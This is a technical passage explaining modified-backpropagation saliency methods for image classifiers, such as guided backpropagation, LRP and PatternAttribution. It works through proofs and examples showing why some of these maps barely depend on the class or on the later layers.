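# Do explanations made by modified backpropagation depend on the input and the model?

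## What modified backpropagation is, and three things an explanation can depend on

Modified backpropagation is a family of methods for explaining the output of an image classifier. An image classifier, usually a neural network, takes in the pixels of a picture and returns a score for each possible class, such as "Persian cat" or "saxophone", but no reasons. The methods start from one of those scores and send it backwards through the network, layer by layer, to give each pixel a number for its part in the model's output. These numbers form a picture called a saliency map. Researchers use saliency maps to check that a classifier responds to the animal in a picture and not to the lawn behind it. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2020) mentions work that applied one of these methods to locate evidence of Alzheimer's disease in brain scans.

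Ordinary backpropagation computes the gradient, which measures how much the network's score for a class would change if each pixel changed a little. The modified methods replace some step of that calculation, and their maps usually look cleaner. Since 2018, however, several groups have published proofs and experiments indicating that many of these maps barely change when the user picks a different class to explain, or when someone replaces the weights in the network's last layers with random numbers. If so, a viewer learns little from such a map about the decision it should explain. The answer differs from method to method.

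### The network and its gradient

The networks in question alternate two operations. A layer multiplies its input by a matrix of learned weights, then applies a ReLU (rectified linear unit), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones by zero. Write h₀ = x for the image as one long list of pixel values, Wₗ for the weight matrix of layer l, and [ ]⁺ for the ReLU. Each hidden layer then computes

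hₗ = [Wₗ hₗ₋₁]⁺

and the last layer gives f(x) = Wₙ hₙ₋₁, a list of logits. A logit is the network's raw score for one class, before conversion to a probability. This is essentially the notation of Sixt and colleagues, who fold the constant terms (biases) into the matrices. Convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image, fit the same scheme because a convolution is a matrix multiplication with many repeated and zero entries.

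For any one image, each hidden neuron is either active or silent. So the ReLU of layer l acts on that image as a mask Mₗ, a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every active neuron and a 0 for every silent one. Close to that image the whole network is a plain linear function, and its gradient for class k is

∂fₖ/∂x = W₁ᵀ M₁ W₂ᵀ M₂ … Wₙ₋₁ᵀ Mₙ₋₁ Wₙᵀ vₖ

where ᵀ marks a transposed matrix and vₖ is a list of zeros with a single 1 at position k. The product reads from right to left. The vector vₖ selects the class, Wₙᵀ turns it into the weights that connect the last hidden layer to that class, and from there each mask deletes the signal at silent neurons while each transposed matrix carries the rest down one layer.

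Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, turned this gradient into a saliency map by taking its magnitude at each pixel (for colour images, the largest magnitude among the colour channels). Bright pixels are those where a small change would move the class score the most. The maps contain information about where objects are. When the same group used them to draw boxes around objects in a 2013 contest, their error rate was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, though their network had never trained on object positions. But the maps are speckled and hard to read. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, call them "normally very noisy", and much of the later work tries to produce better pictures.

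### Rules that change the ReLU step

In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) used DeconvNet, short for deconvolutional network, to see which pattern in an image had activated a given neuron. They ran the network in reverse with transposed filters. Activations after a ReLU are never negative, and they reasoned that a reconstruction of those activations should not be negative either, so they applied a ReLU to the backward signal as well. Max-pooling layers keep only the largest value in each small patch, and the reverse pass put the signal back at the recorded positions of those maxima. Simonyan and colleagues pointed out that all of this matches the gradient except the ReLU step. There, the gradient sets the signal to zero at neurons that were inactive in the forward pass, while DeconvNet sets it to zero wherever the backward signal itself is negative.

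Guided backpropagation does both, setting the signal at a neuron to zero if either the forward activation or the backward signal is negative. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues introduced it in *Striving for Simplicity* (2014) because DeconvNet failed to produce sharp, recognisable structure from the higher layers of their network, which had no max-pooling. They reasoned that negative signals belong to neurons that lower the score under study, so blocking them leaves only support for it. They acknowledged that the result is "an imputed version" of the gradient, not the true gradient.

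Both methods leave the weights alone. In a network with no ReLUs they would reduce to the gradient exactly, as Nie and colleagues note.

### Rules that share out relevance

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* because they objected to the gradient on principle, not only to how it looks. A derivative at x describes how the score would change from its current value, but is not directly related to the value itself. They wanted to split f(x) into pixel scores that add up to it. LRP starts from the logit, treats it as the relevance of the output neuron, and divides each neuron's relevance among its inputs in proportion to their contributions. The contribution of input neuron j to neuron i is j's activation times the connecting weight, zᵢⱼ = wᵢⱼhⱼ.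 Apart from what the biases absorb, the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer.

The simplest version is LRP-0, also known as the z rule. When positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, its denominator approaches zero and the shares can grow without limit. Bach and colleagues proposed two fixes. One adds a small constant to the denominator, which absorbs some relevance. The other, LRP-αβ, handles positive and negative contributions separately and weights them by α and β, with α − β = 1. (The original paper has a plus sign in the formula and α + β = 1, so its β is the negative of this one.) Setting α = 1 and β = 0 drops the negative contributions. This is the z+ rule, or LRP-α1β0, which Excitation Backprop and deep Taylor decomposition also use. The derivation of deep Taylor decomposition relies on reference inputs called root points.

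In the table, rᵢ is the signal arriving at output neuron i of a layer, and mᵢ is 1 if that neuron was active and 0 otherwise. The superscripts ⁺ and ⁻ keep only the positive or only the negative part of a number. In the sums, i indexes the layer's outputs and p its inputs.

| Rule | Signal passed to input neuron j | Change from the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Σᵢ wᵢⱼ mᵢ rᵢ | None |
| DeconvNet | Σᵢ wᵢⱼ [rᵢ]⁺ | Masks by the sign of the backward signal instead of the forward activation |
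| Guided backpropagation | Σᵢ wᵢⱼ mᵢ [rᵢ]⁺ | Applies both masks |
| LRP-0 (z rule) | Σᵢ (zᵢⱼ / Σₚ zᵢₚ) rᵢ | Passes on shares of contributions instead of weights |
| LRP-αβ | Σᵢ (α zᵢⱼ⁺ / Σₚ zᵢₚ⁺ − β zᵢⱼ⁻ / Σₚ zᵢₚ⁻) rᵢ | Shares out positive and negative contributions separately |
| z+ rule (LRP-α1β0) | Σᵢ (zᵢⱼ⁺ / Σₚ zᵢₚ⁺) rᵢ | Ignores negative contributions |

The LRP rules need no mask, because a silent neuron has activation zero, contributes nothing to the layer above and so receives no relevance.

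In networks built from linear, ReLU and max-pooling layers, LRP-0 gives the same map as gradient × input, the gradient multiplied pixel by pixel by the image. Suppose every neuron i in some layer has relevance hᵢgᵢ, its activation times its gradient. For an active neuron the denominator Σₚ zᵢₚ equals hᵢ, so hᵢ cancels and input j receives wᵢⱼhⱼgᵢ. Summing over the active neurons gives hⱼ times the gradient at j, so relevance has the same form in the layer below, and in every layer down to the pixels. Sixt and colleagues therefore count LRP-0 among the gradient methods. The z+ rule is not equivalent to gradient × input. Its matrices contain no negative numbers, and a long product of them tends towards a rank-1 matrix, which sends every vector to a multiple of one fixed vector.

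### One small layer by hand

Take an image of two pixels, x = (2, 1), and a hidden layer of two neurons, a = [x₁ + x₂]⁺ and b = [2x₁ − x₂]⁺. Both equal 3, so both are active. Let the logit of the class to explain be 2a − b, which is also 3.

For the gradient, the signal reaching the two neurons is (2, −1), the weights that connect them to the logit. Multiplying this signal by the layer's own weights gives 2·(1, 1) − 1·(2, −1) = (0, 3). We can check this by writing out the logit near this image, which is 2(x₁ + x₂) − (2x₁ − x₂) = 3x₂. The first pixel cancels out, so the gradient is again (0, 3).

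Guided backpropagation deletes the −1 because it is negative, which leaves 2·(1, 1) = (2, 2). The first pixel gets the same score as the second, even though small changes to the first pixel do not change the logit. DeconvNet gives the same map here because both neurons are active.

The z+ rule starts with relevance 3 at the logit. Only neuron a contributes positively, so it receives all 3. Its two inputs contributed 2 and 1, and the relevance splits in that ratio, giving (2, 1). This equals the image because neuron a weighs both pixels equally. LRP-0 keeps the negative contribution, so neuron a gets 6 and neuron b gets −3. These become (4, 2) and (−4, 1) at the pixels and add up to (0, 3), the same as gradient × input.

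Someone who favours the z+ rule could reply that (2, 1) is a fair answer if the user is asking which pixels fed the neurons that supported the class. The first pixel did play a part in that, and the cancellation through neuron b doesn't matter for that question. We can't determine from a two-neuron example which question a user ought to ask, but we can see that the choice of rule can decide whether a pixel gets the highest score or none.

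A second class has the logit −a + 2b, which is again 3 for this image. The gradient becomes (3, −3), guided backpropagation gives (4, −2) and the z+ rule gives (3, 0). Every map has changed with the class, so the definitions of these rules don't make them ignore it. The insensitivity that later work reports arises with more layers for the z+ rule and with large numbers of filters for guided backpropagation.

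### The image, the class and the later layers

The question of whether an explanation depends on the input and the model contains three separate questions, which can have different answers for the same method. The first is whether the map changes when the image changes. The second is whether it changes when the user explains another class for the same image. The third is whether it changes when somebody alters the weights of the later layers, those nearer the output.

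A linear model shows that an explanation can depend on the model and the class without depending on the input. Let the score for one class be 2x₁ − x₂, so that w = (2, −1). The gradient is then (2, −1) for every input, though other classes would have other weights and so other gradients. Gradient × input does vary with the input. It gives (2, −3) for the image x = (1, 3) and (6, −1) for x = (3, 1), and these add up to the two scores, −1 and 5. The gradient isn't wrong here, because this model applies the same weights to every image. Simonyan and colleagues began from such a linear model, in which the size of each weight gives the importance of its pixel.

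In a ReLU network, the gradient varies with the image only through the masks. In the two-pixel example, moving from (2, 1) to (1, 4) turns off neuron b and changes the first class's gradient from (0, 3) to (2, 2). Multiplying any fixed map by the input is enough to make it depend on the image. A copy of the photograph would depend entirely on the image but contain no information about the classifier.

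Most users assume that an explanation depends on the class. If a photograph contains a cat and a dog, the map for "cat" should differ from the map for "dog". LRP was presented as class-dependent. *What is relevant in a text document?*, which applies the method to text classifiers, describes it as producing one relevance value per input variable for every possible target class, with the sign showing whether the variable is evidence for or against that class.

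The later layers matter because they turn features that many classes share into a decision about one of them. Dependence on these layers is closely tied to dependence on the class. For the last layer the tie is exact, because explaining class B instead of class A is the same calculation as explaining class A after swapping the two classes' rows in the last weight matrix. A map that stays the same whatever the last matrix contains must therefore stay the same for every class. But a map that stays the same for every class can still depend on the later layers. For example, a map of everything that excites the middle of the network would not vary with the class, but retraining those middle layers would change it. Altering a late layer leaves all the earlier activations and masks in place. The backward rules use them, so a map can still show the outlines of the photograph even when the network's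 output has become meaningless.

### What normalisation hides

Software usually rescales the numbers in a saliency map to a fixed range of colours before people see them. In one of their experiments, Bach and colleagues divided each map by its largest absolute value so that it ran from −1 to 1. The medical heatmaps in *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* have the same range, with red for evidence in favour of a class and blue for evidence against it. Dividing by the largest absolute value turns both (2, 1) and (200, 100) into (1, 0.5), so the two maps look identical. If changing the class or a late layer only multiplies the map by a positive constant, the viewer therefore sees no change. A negative constant would still be visible because it would swap red and blue.

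This weakens the defence that LRP's pixel scores must reflect the class because they add up to the logit. The scores can add up to the right logit for each of a thousand classes while all thousand maps have the same shape, because the sum fixes only the scale, which the display removes. Bach and colleagues also said that adding up is not enough. They gave an example of a rule for a linear classifier that conserves relevance but gives every input the same sign as the prediction, so that no pixel ever counts as evidence against the prediction. They thought this unrealistic for many classification problems.

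### Why a sharp map proves little

Much of the early case for guided backpropagation was based on how its images looked. Springenberg and colleagues compared them with DeconvNet's by eye and found them cleaner. In *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues (2016) compared several methods side by side and took the sharpness of guided backpropagation's images as a sign of progress in the field. They also observed, from two example images, that networks with lower error rates gave more sharply focused maps, and offered this as an example of how visualisation can help explain performance.

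Judging a map by eye is unreliable because the viewer can compare it only with the photograph. A simple edge filter would draw the outline of a bird in the photograph without any classifier, yet a viewer who sees that outline in the map concludes that the network used it. Nie and colleagues found that in VGG-16, a standard 16-layer image classifier, guided backpropagation and DeconvNet gave clean maps that barely changed with the choice of logit, whereas the gradient gave noisy maps that changed a great deal. They attribute the clean look of the first two to partial recovery of the input image.

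This does not make the plain gradient correct by default. It can be close to zero for a pixel that matters if the score is locally flat there. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, conclude from a survey of the field that every attribution method relies on assumptions. But a correct map may look wrong. Zeiler and Fergus encountered this when they slid a grey square over a photograph of people and a dog. The strongest feature in the network's top convolutional layer picked out the people's faces, and its DeconvNet picture showed them clearly, but the score for the correct class fell when the square covered the dog.

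## Proof that non-negative backward rules converge to a rank-1 matrix

For a single image, the z+ rule amounts to one fixed matrix per layer. Let Z₁ be the matrix that takes relevance from the first hidden layer down to the pixels, Z₂ the one that takes it from the second hidden layer to the first, and so on up to Zₙ at the logits. Each column belongs to one neuron in the upper layer and lists how that neuron's relevance divides among the neurons below. No entry is negative, and each column adds up to 1 if we leave biases aside. The whole saliency map is then

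Z₁ Z₂ … Zₙ vₖ · fₖ(x)

where vₖ selects the class, as before, and fₖ(x) is its logit. The class appears only at the right-hand end, and the later layers are the matrices next to it.

Sixt and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, a long product of non-negative matrices tends towards a rank-1 matrix. Such a matrix can be written as C = cγᵀ, a column c times a row γᵀ, and it turns any vector v into c times the number γᵀv. So once the product Z₁ … Zₘ of the lower layers has this form, the map's pattern is always c, and everything to the right of Zₘ can change only the map's strength or sign.

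The result also covers Excitation Backprop and deep Taylor decomposition, the other two methods that use the z+ rule. Deep Taylor decomposition has further rules for layers whose inputs can be negative or have fixed bounds, and these are also designed to give non-negative relevance.

### An example with two neurons per layer

Suppose every layer has two neurons and the same matrix, [[0.7, 0.4], [0.3, 0.6]], where the inner brackets are rows. The first upper neuron passes 70% of its relevance to the first lower neuron and 30% to the second. The second upper neuron passes 40% to the first lower neuron and 60% to the second. To explain class 1, we put all the relevance on the first neuron at the top, so the map is the first column of the product of the layer matrices. For class 2, it is the second column.

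The table shows both columns through three layers, next to the same calculation for a matrix with negative entries, [[1.5, −0.5], [−0.5, 1.5]]. The gap is the absolute difference between the columns' first entries.

| Layers | Columns, non-negative matrix | Gap | Columns, matrix with negative entries | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.7, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.6) | 0.3 | (1.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 1.5) | 2 |
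| 2 | (0.61, 0.39) and (0.52, 0.48) | 0.09 | (2.5, −1.5) and (−1.5, 2.5) | 4 |
| 3 | (0.583, 0.417) and (0.556, 0.444) | 0.027 | (4.5, −3.5) and (−3.5, 4.5) | 8 |

Each further layer with the non-negative matrix multiplies the gap by 0.3, because the matrix shrinks the difference between the two classes, (1, −1), to (0.3, −0.3). The matrix leaves (4/7, 3/7), or about (0.571, 0.429), unchanged, so both columns approach it. After fourteen layers the gap is about 5 × 10⁻⁸, less than the step between neighbouring 32-bit numbers of this size, so the two maps are practically the same in ordinary computer arithmetic.

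The example also shows why the later layers have little effect on the map while the early ones still matter. If we replace the top matrix of three layers with any other whose columns are non-negative and add up to 1, the map is a weighted average of the two columns that the lower layers produce, (0.61, 0.39) and (0.52, 0.48). The first pixel's share therefore stays between 0.52 and 0.61. If we instead replace the bottom matrix with [[0.2, 0.1], [0.8, 0.9]], the first pixel's share falls to about 0.16 for class 1 and 0.15 for class 2.

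We can also view the backward pass as a random walk. A walker starts at the neuron for the chosen class and moves down one layer at a time, picking each next neuron with a probability equal to its share. A pixel's value in the map is the logit times the probability that the walk ends at that pixel. After enough steps, where the walker ends up depends very little on where it started.

### The theorem and its exceptions

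Theorem 1 of Sixt and colleagues concerns an infinite sequence of non-negative matrices A₁, A₂, A₃, … that can be multiplied in order and whose sizes are bounded. No matrix may have a column of zeros, and the sequence must converge to a limit (if the matrices come in several sizes, those of each size must converge to their own limit). If no limit has a zero column or a pair of orthogonal columns, the product of all the matrices converges to a rank-1 matrix.

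The convergence can be pictured as a shrinking cone. The columns of a non-negative matrix have no negative coordinates, and together they span a cone. When we multiply by the next non-negative matrix, each new column is a sum of old columns with non-negative weights, so it lies inside the old cone. The cone therefore cannot widen, and the theorem's conditions ensure that it keeps narrowing towards a single direction. In the two-neuron example, the angle between the columns shrinks from 33° to 10° to 3°.

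One exception is a pair of orthogonal columns. Two non-negative columns are orthogonal only if no entry is positive in both, so they belong to two neurons that share no positively contributing input. The identity matrix is the simplest example, and a product of any number of identity matrices still keeps the two signals separate. Another exception is a zero column, which belongs to a neuron with no positive contribution from below. Orthogonal columns in a finite number of layers do not affect the theorem, because its condition applies to the limit.

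### The proof by the largest angle

Let Mₙ be the product of the first n matrices, and let sₙ be the cosine of the largest angle between any two of its columns. A cosine of 1 means two vectors point the same way, so the task is to show that sₙ approaches 1.

The proof first establishes that sₙ never falls. Scale the columns v₁, v₂, … of Mₙ to length 1, which leaves the angles alone. Two columns of the next product are then sums of these vectors, one with weights aᵢ and the other with weights bⱼ, and the cosine between them is

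Σᵢⱼ aᵢ bⱼ ⟨vᵢ, vⱼ⟩ / ( ‖Σᵢ aᵢ vᵢ‖ · ‖Σⱼ bⱼ vⱼ‖ )

where ⟨ , ⟩ is the inner product and ‖ ‖ the length. Each ⟨vᵢ, vⱼ⟩ is at least sₙ. As no weight is negative, the numerator is therefore at least sₙ times (Σaᵢ)(Σbⱼ). A sum of vectors is never longer than their lengths added together, so the denominator is at most (Σaᵢ)(Σbⱼ). The quotient is therefore at least sₙ. With negative weights the bound on the numerator would fail, and this is where the proof needs the matrices to be non-negative.

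Since sₙ never falls and cannot exceed 1, it converges. Suppose its limit is below 1. Then either the angle between some pair of columns of Mₙ is repeatedly smaller than the widest angle by at least a fixed percentage, or all the angles approach the same positive value. In the first case, the numerator exceeds its bound whenever the next matrix puts weight on that pair. In the second, the vectors in each sum still point in different directions, so the sum is shorter than their combined lengths and the denominator falls below its bound. Either way, sₙ repeatedly grows by a constant factor and would eventually exceed 1, which is a contradiction.

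The argument fails only if the weights that produce this growth vanish in the limit. Sixt and colleagues find that, apart from matrices that already have rank 1, the limit matrices that allow this are those with a zero column, two orthogonal columns, or a column with a single non-zero entry.

The last of these appears in the final line of the proof but not in the statement of the theorem, and without it the statement is false. For example, if every layer's matrix is [[1, 1], [0, 2]], its columns (1, 0) and (1, 2) are neither zero nor orthogonal. The product of n layers has columns (1, 0) and (2ⁿ − 1, 2ⁿ), and the angle between them tends to 45° instead of zero.

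This error does not affect the z+ rule, whose columns sum to 1. If we divide each column of the counterexample by its sum, we get [[1, 1/3], [0, 2/3]], and the gap between the classes falls by a third at every layer. In general, define the overlap of two columns as the sum of the smaller value in each row. Two random walkers that start from different neurons can then land on the same neuron with probability equal to the overlap, and can move together from there. So each layer multiplies the gap by at most one minus the smallest overlap between any two of its columns. For (0.7, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.6), the overlap is 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7, which again gives the factor 0.3. This standard Markov chain argument does not require a limit matrix.

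### Older results and the speed of convergence

Mathematicians knew most of this before it was applied to saliency maps. Hajnal proved a similar result for square matrices in *On Products of Non-Negative Matrices* (1976), and Friedland proved another in *Convergence of products of matrices in projective spaces* (2006). Sixt and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem follows from Friedland's. Because the matrix sizes are bounded, one can multiply neighbouring matrices in groups whose products are square, then apply the older theorem to those products. Sixt and colleagues give their own proof because it uses only angles and no algebraic geometry. Cohn and Nerman, in *On Products of Nonnegative Matrices*, rewrite such products in terms of stochastic matrices, the transition tables of Markov chains, which formalizes the random walk above.

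How fast the columns align depends on the matrices. According to *Contractive inhomogeneous products of non-negative matrices* (1979), a suitable distance between the results for two positive starting vectors decays at least exponentially when the matrices come from an "ergodic set". An important condition is that any product of some fixed number of matrices from the set has only positive entries. Exponential decay is not guaranteed in general, and *Almost sure convergence of products of 2 × 2 nonnegative matrices* (2013) gives examples with a rate of 1/n. The simplest has the matrix [[1, 1], [0, 1]] in every layer. After n layers the columns are (1, 0) and (n, 1), so the angle between them is roughly 1/n, which is still more than 3° at 16 layers.

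### Negative entries make an escape possible

In the right half of the table, the gap between the two classes doubles with every layer. The columns of this matrix also sum to 1, so a fixed column sum does not cause the collapse. The cone argument fails here because a negative weight subtracts one column from another, and the result can point outside the old cone. Sixt and colleagues therefore stress negative relevance as the way to avoid a rank-1 matrix.

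But a growing gap doesn't guarantee two different pictures. After three layers, dividing each column by its largest absolute value gives (1, −0.78) and (−0.78, 1). With more layers, these approach (1, −1) and (−1, 1), so this product also tends to a rank-1 matrix after rescaling. The pictures for the two classes then differ only in sign, which swaps red and blue.

The rotation [[0.8, −0.6], [0.6, 0.8]] does keep the classes apart. It turns both columns by the same angle, so the angle between them stays at 90° at any depth. A rule with negative entries can behave like the rotation or like the matrix in the table, depending on the values of the entries, so Theorem 1 doesn't determine whether LRP-αβ converges when β is above zero. Sixt and colleagues measured this case and found that the common choice α = 2, β = 1 still converges.

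### Why the map still follows the image

The theorem allows a z+ map to change with the photograph, because the entries of Zₗ come from contributions, which include the activations. This is easy to see in the form of the rule that Alber (2019) gives in *Software and application patterns for explanation methods*, where the last step multiplies the result, neuron by neuron, by the layer's input. A new photograph has new activations and so new matrices, including the matrices near the pixels, which determine c. The map therefore depends on the image and on the early layers even in the converged case.

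The w² rule, another rule from deep Taylor decomposition, divides a neuron's relevance among its inputs in proportion to the squared weights (Sixt and Landgraf, 2022, *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*). A neuron with weights (1, 2) gives its inputs 1/5 and 4/5 of its relevance, whatever the input values. By contrast, under the z+ rule the same neuron gives them 3/5 and 2/5 when the inputs are (3, 1), and 1/7 and 6/7 when they are (1, 3).

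Suppose every layer used the w² rule, with no ReLU masks and no recorded max-pooling positions. The following conclusions are derived from the formula, not from experiments. The backward matrices Q₁, Q₂, …, Qₙ would contain only trained weights, so their product would be the same for all images. The map for class k would be the logit fₖ(x) times column k of that product. Normalising the map removes the size of the logit, so every image would get the same map for a given class, up to sign. Because the squared weights are never negative, the columns for different classes would also converge in direction, and a deep enough network would produce nearly the same map for all images and all classes.

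Nobody would mistake a map for an explanation if it were the same for a cat and a saxophone. The z+ rule's map is also insensitive to the class, but it follows the outlines of each image, so a user who looks at one map per image has no reason to suspect a problem. In practice, deep Taylor decomposition avoids the extreme case because it was originally proposed with the z+ rule in all layers except the first.

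ReLU masks would make even a pure w² map vary with the image, because different images activate different neurons, but they would not make the map sensitive to the class. A mask sets some entries of a matrix to zero and leaves the others non-negative, so the cone argument still applies to the neurons that remain. Sixt and colleagues therefore reject an earlier suggestion by Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018) that missing masks and missing max-pooling positions caused the poor class sensitivity of such maps.

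### Finite depth and convolutions

Theorem 1 is about a limit, and a real network has a finite number of layers, so we can't tell from the theorem alone how close a 16-layer network comes to rank 1. Sixt and colleagues allow that the product of the lower layers' matrices may match a rank-1 matrix up to rounding error, or that the next matrix may still change the direction somewhat. Either way, a layer has less influence the farther it is from the input.

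They state that dense layers, in which every neuron connects to all neurons of the layer below, meet the theorem's conditions. A 1×1 convolution does not, because it mixes channels only within each position of the image grid. Matrix columns that belong to different positions are therefore orthogonal, which is one of the excluded cases. The relevance still converges to a fixed pattern across the channels at each position, but the layers above determine how much relevance each position gets.

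With larger kernels, relevance spreads sideways as it passes down through the layers. Two neurons in opposite corners of a 7×7 grid share no input in a single 3×3 convolution. After three such convolutions, both connect to the middle of the grid and so share an input. On a 14×14 grid, this takes seven convolutions. Global convergence, where the whole map takes on one fixed pattern, is therefore slower for convolutions than for dense layers, and it is fastest on small grids. Sixt and colleagues still find considerable global convergence in ResNet-50, a 50-layer network whose last group of convolutions works on a 7×7 grid.

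ResNet-50 also has skip connections, which copy a layer's input past the layer and add it to the output. The copy corresponds to an identity matrix, which slows the convergence. If half the relevance in the two-neuron example passed through the skip connection, the matrix would become [[0.85, 0.2], [0.15, 0.8]] and each layer would multiply the gap by 0.65 instead of 0.3. Ten such layers would still reduce the gap to about 0.013.

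Local convergence matters most when someone uses the z+ rule in the convolutional layers and LRP-0 in the dense layers above them. According to Sixt and Landgraf, the z+ rule then produces a fixed map, and the dense layers can only brighten or dim its parts on a coarse grid. If the last convolutional layer has 8×8 positions, changing the class can affect 64 brightness values but not the detail within each part.

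### Simulations with random matrices

The proof shows that sₙ increases by some factor at each step, but these factors must shrink towards 1 as sₙ approaches its ceiling, so the proof does not establish exponential convergence. To find out how fast convergence is in practice, Sixt and colleagues simulated chains of random matrices with the layer sizes of VGG-16, starting from the last layer. They treated every convolution as 1×1, so a 3×3 kernel between 256 and 128 channels became a single 256×128 matrix. They then measured the median cosine between the columns of the matrix product.

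The experiment compared chains of different kinds of matrices. Some had normally distributed entries, some had the same entries with a ReLU after each multiplication, and some used VGG-16's learned weights with a ReLU. The non-negative chains used stochastic matrices, matrices whose negative entries were set to zero (about half of all entries), or matrices of absolute values. All the non-negative chains converged exponentially and reached a single direction, up to rounding error, after seven multiplications. Zeros in half the entries slowed convergence only a little.

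Wide layers make the columns converge quickly because each new column is a randomly weighted average of several hundred old columns, and two such averages are very similar. By a rough calculation, for a layer of 512 neurons with half its entries at zero, one minus the cosine between two columns falls to about 1/240 of its value at each step once the columns are fairly close.

In another simulation, they kept the negative entries but weighted them separately by β. The chains still converged for β below 4, so the later tests included LRP with α = 5 and β = 4.

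These simulations probably overstate how fast the matrix product converges in a trained network, because independent random columns overlap heavily, whereas trained neurons can specialise and share few inputs. The 1×1 simplification also leaves out image positions, so the result concerns local convergence. The paper's measurements on trained networks still show convergence, with cosines above 0.99 for the z+ rule.

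### PatternNet and PatternAttribution

PatternNet and PatternAttribution also converge, although Theorem 1 does not cover them. Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017) introduced both methods in *Learning how to explain neural networks* because they thought that a neuron's weights are the wrong thing to send backwards. Their argument starts from a linear model with two inputs. The quantity to predict, y, enters the data along the direction (1, 0), which they call the signal. A disturbance unrelated to y, which they call the distractor, enters along (1, 1). The best weight vector is (1, −1) because it cancels the distractor. The second input therefore has a weight as large in magnitude as the first one's, even though it contains no signal. The direction of the weights depends largely on what the model has to filter out.

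They proposed to learn a "pattern" for each neuron from data, the direction in which the neuron's inputs vary along with its output. In the notation of Sixt and colleagues, the pattern for weight vector w is

a = cov[h] w / (wᵀ cov[h] w)

where cov[h] is the covariance matrix of the layer's inputs. For the linear model this works exactly. If signal and distractor are independent, the distractor drops out, since (1, 1) is orthogonal to w, and the pattern is (1, 0). PatternNet sends the signal backwards with patterns in place of weights. PatternAttribution uses the weights multiplied entry by entry with the patterns.

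The formula for a also explains why PatternNet tends to collapse. Each pattern in a layer is a weight vector multiplied by the same covariance matrix. This is similar to one step of power iteration, which finds a matrix's dominant eigenvector, the direction the matrix stretches the most, by repeatedly multiplying a starting vector by the matrix and rescaling the result. The multiplication therefore shifts all the patterns towards the main direction in which the layer's inputs vary. Sixt and colleagues checked this with singular values, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches along its principal directions. For almost all the VGG-16 pattern matrices, the largest singular value was more than 6 times the second largest.

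A high ratio in every layer is strong evidence of convergence but doesn't prove it, because the favoured directions must also match from one layer to the next. For example, if one layer stretches the first coordinate by 6 and the next stretches the second by 6, together they multiply both coordinates by 6 and favour neither. The paper also questions whether convergence is a fault in PatternNet, which is meant to recover the signal in the data and may be right to find a single direction.

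They have no proof for PatternAttribution, because a weight and the matching entry of the pattern can have opposite signs, so the matrices may contain negative numbers. The definition of the pattern a makes wᵀa equal to 1, so each neuron's total relevance is conserved, but the matrix [[1.5, −0.5], [−0.5, 1.5]] also conserves totals and the theorem doesn't cover it, because it has negative entries. They instead looked at singular values again, and found that the entry-by-entry product of weights and patterns had a much more dominant first singular value than the weights alone. When they measured how well the favoured directions of neighbouring layers aligned, the dominance weakened for the plain weights and increased in some layers for PatternAttribution. These measurements come from a single set of pattern matrices, as they acknowledge, and from 3×3 kernels that they had cut into 1×1 slices.

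Patterns, like weights, do not change after training, so without a ReLU mask or recorded max-pooling positions, the derivation for the w² rule would apply here too, and every photograph would have the same map for a given class. The formulas that Sixt and colleagues give for PatternNet and PatternAttribution contain no mask. But Kindermans and colleagues write that in deep Taylor decomposition an inactive ReLU stops the redistribution of relevance just as it stops the gradient, and they present PatternAttribution as an extension of that method. This is good evidence that PatternAttribution keeps the mask. The evidence for PatternNet is less direct, since it is not a deep Taylor method. But it very probably keeps the mask too, because a backward pass that used nothing from the image could not show what a network detected in a photograph.

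### An experiment that removes weights

Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, think the rank-1 account predicts too much insensitivity, because they read it as implying that a map stays the same under any change to the top layers' weights. They instead attribute the insensitivity to an alignment between the backward signal and the network's activations, which random weights leave intact but other changes can destroy.

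To separate the two accounts, they deleted weights instead of randomising them. They kept only 0.25% of the input neurons in the linear layers, and kept only the first row and first column of each kernel in the convolutional layers. The maps lost far more of their content than under randomisation. The paper shows this comparison in pictures, without a numerical score.

The objection is clearly right about guided backpropagation and RectGrad, a related method that blocks backward signals with a low contribution. Neither method uses non-negative matrices, so Theorem 1 cannot explain why they are insensitive. For the z+ rule, we need to know whether the deletion produces the columns that the theorem excludes.

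Keeping so few weights can make columns orthogonal, at least in the dense layers. The last two dense layers of VGG-16 have 4,096 inputs each, and 0.25% of that is about ten. If half the surviving weights are positive and all ten inputs are active, two neurons share no positive contribution with probability 0.75¹⁰, or about 6%, and their columns are then orthogonal. If only five inputs are active, the probability rises to 24%, and about 3% of the neurons have no positive contribution at all, which gives a zero column. Randomising all 4,096 weights of each neuron practically never has this effect. In the convolutional layers, each kernel keeps five of its nine weights, so across hundreds of channels neighbouring columns still overlap considerably.

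These exceptions do not fully answer Zheng and colleagues. If the lower layers were unchanged and their product already had rank 1 for the whole image, no deletion above them could change the pattern, whether or not the columns were orthogonal. So if the pattern did change, the product of VGG-16's lower layers had not converged to rank 1 for the whole image.

Local convergence allows for such a change. The first dense layer of VGG-16 takes 25,088 inputs, 512 for each position of a 7×7 grid, and keeping 0.25% leaves about 63. If these are scattered at random, they miss about 13 of the 49 positions, and more if many of the 63 are inactive. No relevance enters the convolutional layers at the missed positions, so whole patches of the map could fade. Random weights spread relevance over the entire grid. The experiment therefore counts against the claim that no change to the top layers of VGG-16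 affects z+ maps, but it is compatible with what Sixt and colleagues wrote about convolutions. A more decisive test would compare the pattern across channels at the surviving positions before and after the deletion. If convergence is local, the pattern should stay nearly the same.

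## Proof that guided backpropagation and DeconvNet reproduce the image

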